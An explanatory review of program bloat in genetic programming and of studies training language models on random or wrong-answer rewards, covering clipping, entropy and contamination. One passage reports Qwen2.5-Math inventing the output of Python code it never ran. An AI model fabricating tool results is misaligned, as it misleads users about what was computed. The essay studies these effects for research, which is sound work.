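Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually as trees. In a simple logic program, each inner node is an operation such as AND, and each leaf is an input. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. Over many generations, programs tend to grow much longer without gaining fitness, which researchers call bloat. Most of the extra code has no effect on the output. For example, if one input to an AND is always 0, the result is 0 whatever the other branch computes, even if that branch has thousands of nodes.

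*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews the main explanations for why programs grow. One is that there are many more long programs than short ones with the same behavior. Once a search stops finding better programs, it mostly finds new ones that behave like the best one so far, and most of those are longer.

Useless code can also protect a program's descendants. If 100 nodes matter in a tree of 200, half of all crossover points fall on code that matters, but if the same 100 nodes are in a tree of 20,000, only 0.5% do. Larger trees are therefore more likely to have children that work as well as they do, an advantage similar to mutational robustness. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (Naik and Dabhi, 2013) describes a related effect called removal bias. Useless code tends to lie near the leaves, so harmless cuts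 usually remove small branches, while the branches that replace them can be any size.

According to the third explanation, crossover bias, crossover produces many small trees and a few large ones. Crossover alone doesn't change the average size, because what one tree loses another can gain. For example, crossover might turn four trees of 20 nodes into trees of 2, 8, 25 and 45 nodes. The average is still 20, but if the smallest tree is too short to solve the task and selection removes it, the average rises to 26.

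### Growth after a perfect score

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let programs evolve far longer than usual. The task was to compute a logic function of six inputs, with a perfect score of 64. Each population had 500 programs, and new programs came only from crossover.

In one run, generation 312 was the first in which every tree in the population had a perfect score. The trees kept growing until generation 5,355, when one reached the limit of a million nodes. A typical tree in generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which only 141 affected its output.

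Selection continued to act because crossover still occasionally damaged a child. One damaged program affects only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that choose the next parents, but this was enough to sustain growth over thousands of generations. In 90% of 6,695 such cases, the parent that supplied the child's root was smaller than average. Damaged children tended to be small too, so removing them raised the average size.

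These results support the protection explanation, since the parents had perfect scores and differed in how often crossover damaged their children. The abundance of long programs doesn't explain the growth by itself, because average size rose and fell apparently at random when Langdon switched selection off for many generations. Crossover bias may matter more early in a run, when many short programs can't solve the task. Some long periods of shrinkage were too consistent to be chance, and neither Langdon nor any of these explanations could account for them.

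Protection also implies a limit. Once the trees are so large that crossover damages less than about one child per generation, little selection for size remains. Langdon estimates that this happens at a tree size of roughly

population size × number of nodes that matter

or 500 × 497, about 250,000 nodes. For populations of 50, he expected a limit of about 25,000. In ten runs of up to 100,000 generations, the largest trees far exceeded this, with between 3.6 and 115 million nodes, but average size later fell to between 0.01% and 6% of the maximum. The median of the average sizes was 42,507. The limit is therefore loose at best, and Langdon didn't measure how many nodes mattered in these runs. If it holds, a larger population would produce longer programs for the same task and fitness function, which would make their length partly a search artifact.

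### What random fitness can miss

Banzhaf and Bakurov cite Walter Tackett's 1994 finding that programs grow in proportion to the strength of selection and do not bloat when selection ignores fitness. Selection for fitness can't cause bloat by itself, because without crossover or mutation no program could be longer than the longest initial program. Bloat therefore results from an interaction between the objective and the search procedure.

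A test that gives every program a fresh random fitness would miss bloat, which is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. It could even suggest that the search favors short programs, because crossover without informative selection makes them especially common. Finding no trait in such a test therefore doesn't rule out traits that appear only when fitness carries information. Tests that train language models on random rewards have the same limit. To find traits that depend on both the procedure and the objective, researchers also have to vary the procedure on a real objective.

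Pascanu and colleagues argue that training algorithms affect which solution a network reaches, which Kudela and colleagues describe as a reinvention of structural bias. The ideas are related, but random fitness might not reveal the effect in networks, because that effect is on the choice among good solutions to an informative loss. Kudela and colleagues also warn that an algorithm designed to learn from the landscape may behave abnormally when there is nothing to learn, so a bias found on random fitness may not appear in ordinary use.

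As with best-of-N, the result also depends on whether the random scores are redrawn each time. If every possible program behavior had a fixed random score, a high-scoring program would pass its score on to any child that behaved the same way. Selection would again favor programs that crossover rarely damages, so bloat should return.

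## Reinforcement learning on random rewards

Random numbers can replace the reward in reinforcement learning, just as they can replace fitness in an optimizer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models this way in *Spurious Rewards*. Each response to a mathematics problem received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level problems. After 300 steps of training on random rewards, its accuracy had risen by 21.4 percentage points.

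Four other rewards give a sense of scale.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the one the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Qwen models gained about three quarters as much from coin-flip rewards as from correct ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from coin-flip rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains also shrank on newer problems. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

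GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random, a right answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it. Random rewards therefore don't work by often rewarding right answers, even though the model's answers are often right. The probability of a reward hardly mattered. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points even when each response had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward. At that rate, about 98% of groups of 16 responses earn no reward and leave the model unchanged.

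### Python that never runs

Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 solutions contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the program's output to 15 decimal places, and gave the right answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During coin-flip training, the share of solutions with code rose as high as 95.6%.

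Their results after 150 steps, when accuracy had reached 65.0%, show where the gain came from.

| Before training → after | Problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → prose | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Prose → prose | 33 | 15 | 31 |

The model gained 78 correct answers overall, 64 of them on problems where it switched from prose to code. It did slightly worse on problems where it used code both before and after training.

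A simpler experiment supports a causal link between code use and accuracy. Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python, and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using more code helps only a model that already uses it well.

However, code reasoning explains only part of the gain. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only in responses without Python, the model improved as much on MATH-500 as when they rewarded all wrong answers. They suggest that training also encourages other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

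### How a cap could favor likely tokens

Random rewards favor no behavior on average, so something else must have pushed the model toward code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping. In their setup, the model writes a batch of responses, and GRPO then makes eight updates from that batch with a clipping limit of 20%.

| Token's probability since the batch was written | Coin flips favor the response | Coin flips go against it | Average push |
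|---|---|---|---|
| Down more than 20% | up | none | up |
| Within 20% | up | down | none |
| Up more than 20% | none | down | down |

On average, clipping pushes a token's probability back when it moves too far from its starting value. The limits are proportional to that starting value, so likely tokens have more room to move. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise by 0.16, to 0.96, before it meets the upper limit, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002, to 0.012. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a token that starts above about 0.83 never meets the upper limit. Only the lower limit affects it, and that limit can only push its probability up.

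Rare tokens also reach their cap sooner. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 multiplies its odds by 1.2, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.96 multiplies them by 6. Within a batch, coin-flip rewards will often cause the first change but rarely the second.

The cap slows the rise of a rare token's probability but doesn't stop it, because each new batch resets the comparison. A probability that rose by 20% in every batch would go from 0.01 to about 0.8 in 24 batches. The proposed bias is therefore small at each step and has to accumulate over many updates.

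Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by removing it. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose, along with code reasoning and accuracy. Without it, token probabilities stayed about the same and accuracy did not improve reliably. But two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could explain the lack of change. The third deleted clipping from the loss, and some of those runs still reached high accuracy. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues called the mechanism a hypothesis and left the details to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present the clipping bias as something they have shown.

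### Memorized problems and weak baselines

*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites its main figures. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

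These figures are good evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test of reasoning for this model. They don't explain why random rewards would lead the model to produce memorized answers, so an explanation based on contamination also needs a mechanism such as clipping. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling answers. When they rewrote the same problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorized kinds of problems and the code that goes with them, as well as particular answers.

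*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and concludes that middle layers retrieve stored answers while later layers adapt to them. But it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. A model that had merely switched to a better method would also correct some of its answers, so this definition assumes part of what the experiment should establish.

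A simpler possibility is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. Shao's team supported this objection in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which found that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as coin-flip training did. Much of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from overcoming a prompt that suited the model badly. This would still be a real change in behavior, but not an improvement in mathematical skill.

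### Clipping and entropy

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coin-flip experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The training prompt and software may have differed from those used in the original experiment, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the disagreement as unresolved.

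Clipping had a clearer effect on entropy, which fell steadily with clipping, making the model's choices more predictable, and rose without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping lowers entropy, but that neither clipping nor lower entropy explains the gains in accuracy, which could occur with or without clipping.

They also argue that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is less decisive than the experiment, because with coin-flip rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed in the same direction would match it after about 17², or 289, updates.

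Chen and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, correct rewards would give the right responses a total advantage of 12 × 4/16 = 3. Chen and colleagues calculate that coin-flip rewards lose all 3 on average. Their formula for this loss is identical to the formula for the total advantage, so coin flips lose the whole signal on average at any level of accuracy. The variance of the loss does shrink as a model goes from half right to almost always right, which can explain why strong models train more steadily but not why they improve.

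Chen and colleagues offer a distilled Llama model as evidence against contamination. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. But they say the models it came from were contaminated on MATH-500, so its gains can't rule contamination out. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which they consider potentially contaminated, did not gain as much, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains.

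*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two caps have opposite effects on entropy. At most points in a text, one token has nearly all the probability, and the tokens whose probabilities change by more than 20% are mostly rare. The upper cap stops rare tokens from gaining more probability, which keeps it on the most likely token and lowers entropy. The lower cap stops rare tokens from losing more probability, which raises entropy. When both caps are 20%, the upper one has the larger effect.

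Park and colleagues isolated these effects in a single update. They trained a 3B Qwen model for one step with correct rewards, copied the model and its full optimizer state, and changed only the clipping in the next step. The table gives the change in entropy, in thousandths, compared with no clipping.

| Caps in use | Change in entropy |
|---|---|
| Lower only | +0.54 |
| Upper only | −1.57 |
| Both | −0.94 |

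The copies shared the same weights, responses and rewards, so the differences come from the caps. The changes are tiny, but training repeats them over many updates.

The effect persists over whole training runs with correct rewards. Entropy ended higher when the upper cap was removed and lower when the lower cap was removed. For a 7B model, removing the upper cap raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over four test sets, while average accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 38.2%. The five-point increase is only suggestive because each setting had just three runs. Clipping plausibly contributed to the Olmo 3 Instruct models' loss of variety during reinforcement learning, although these experiments did not test that training directly.

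Correct rewards also lower entropy by themselves, because they suppress wrong lines of reasoning. Without the upper clipping limit, entropy rose when rewards were random but fell when they were correct. A random-reward run can therefore show whether clipping raises or lowers entropy, but not whether entropy will rise or fall in ordinary training.

### Two checkpoints with the same responses and rewards

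In the experiments so far, each model learned from its own responses, so differences between models could come from what they wrote or from how they responded to training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used two saved versions (checkpoints) of OLMo 2 7B. One was from the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The other was saved shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on a more selective mixture of data that included school mathematics.

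Each checkpoint generated a set of responses to arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times for each combination. The table gives accuracy on 200 new problems after 500 updates.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
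| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both checkpoints learned from the same responses with the same rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference, though it might in Chen and colleagues' account. Something about the later checkpoint made it respond differently to training.

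The first comparison depends heavily on one run, though. The 16 runs that averaged 4.5 points gained 72 points in total, of which the best run contributed 66.5. The other 15 averaged about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 for the earlier checkpoint without its best run. The second comparison holds up much better, with means of about 11.7 and 2.3 points after removing the best run from each group.

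Mao and colleagues highlight the best runs throughout the paper, including one that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score is best-of-N with training runs as the candidates and the test as the scorer. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, but this selection adds some. In an appendix, the researchers prove that choosing among N runs adds at most log₂ N bits, which is 4 bits for 16 runs. They also point out that a single bit can be enough to separate an excellent run from a poor one. The best run shows that training can reach 80.0%, but the mean is a better guide to what training usually does.

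Average gains also varied greatly between checkpoints. Mao and colleagues took 12 checkpoints from the second stage of OLMo 2's training and trained each with random rewards on responses it wrote as it learned. The mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three checkpoints. The largest mean gain came from only four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

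When accuracy starts low, the average score can rise without a helpful bias. From 13.5%, a random change can lower the score by at most 13.5 points but raise it by as much as 86.5. Some of the gains may also be superficial. The researchers limited responses to 96 tokens and tested with greedy decoding, so a model could score higher just by finishing within the limit or no longer getting stuck in a loop. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers it could already reach more reliably.

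### What the training prompt contributes

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, and in the other they removed this instruction too. They trained a later OLMo 2 checkpoint 32 times in each condition and tested it on real problems. Before training, it had solved 20.5% of them.

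With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every test of every run. Each condition had 32 runs, so both offered the same number of chances to pick a lucky one. The instruction made large gains possible, but the best score doesn't show how much it helped on average. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern.

Both conditions used the same random rewards and checkpoint, but the model wrote different text during training. When instructed to solve a mathematics problem, the model still writes something that resembles a solution, so random updates change the habits it uses for mathematics. Without the instruction, the updates mostly change other habits. Mao and colleagues cite a related 2026 study by Clay and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math improved on mathematics tests after training on mathematics prompts with random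 rewards, but improved little after training on ordinary chat prompts.

### Entropy and code reasoning compared

Unlike an optimizer that starts from evenly spread points, a trained language model starts out much more likely to produce some outputs than others. A random-reward run therefore can't isolate the procedure's effect from the influence of the particular model and prompts.

A network with freshly initialized weights is the closest equivalent to an even start, because it gives every token nearly the same probability. When Park and colleagues trained one on random rewards, its entropy stayed roughly constant. So even the fall in entropy depends on the model, because it requires some tokens to be very likely already. Trained language models generally meet this condition, though, and entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Changing only the caps also changes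 entropy in the direction the theory predicts. Lower entropy is therefore a well-supported example of a trait created by the search procedure.

The case for code reasoning is weaker. Qwen2.5-Math already wrote code in most of its solutions before it was trained on random rewards, so the habit itself came from the model. Clipping may have caused part of the increase during training, but the evidence comes from one team's runs, some of which also differed in the number of updates. Rewarding wrong answers or a filled-in answer box increased code use faster, raising the share of solutions with code to about 90% within 15 steps.

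The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training on uninformative rewards as a control for claims about new methods, much as Lambert does for rejection sampling. The model gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with coin-flip rewards, but researchers can't simply treat the 7.7-point difference as the real learning that correct rewards add, because the two kinds of training changed the model in different ways. After 150 steps, it wrote code for 82% of problems with coin-flip rewards and 47% with correct ones.
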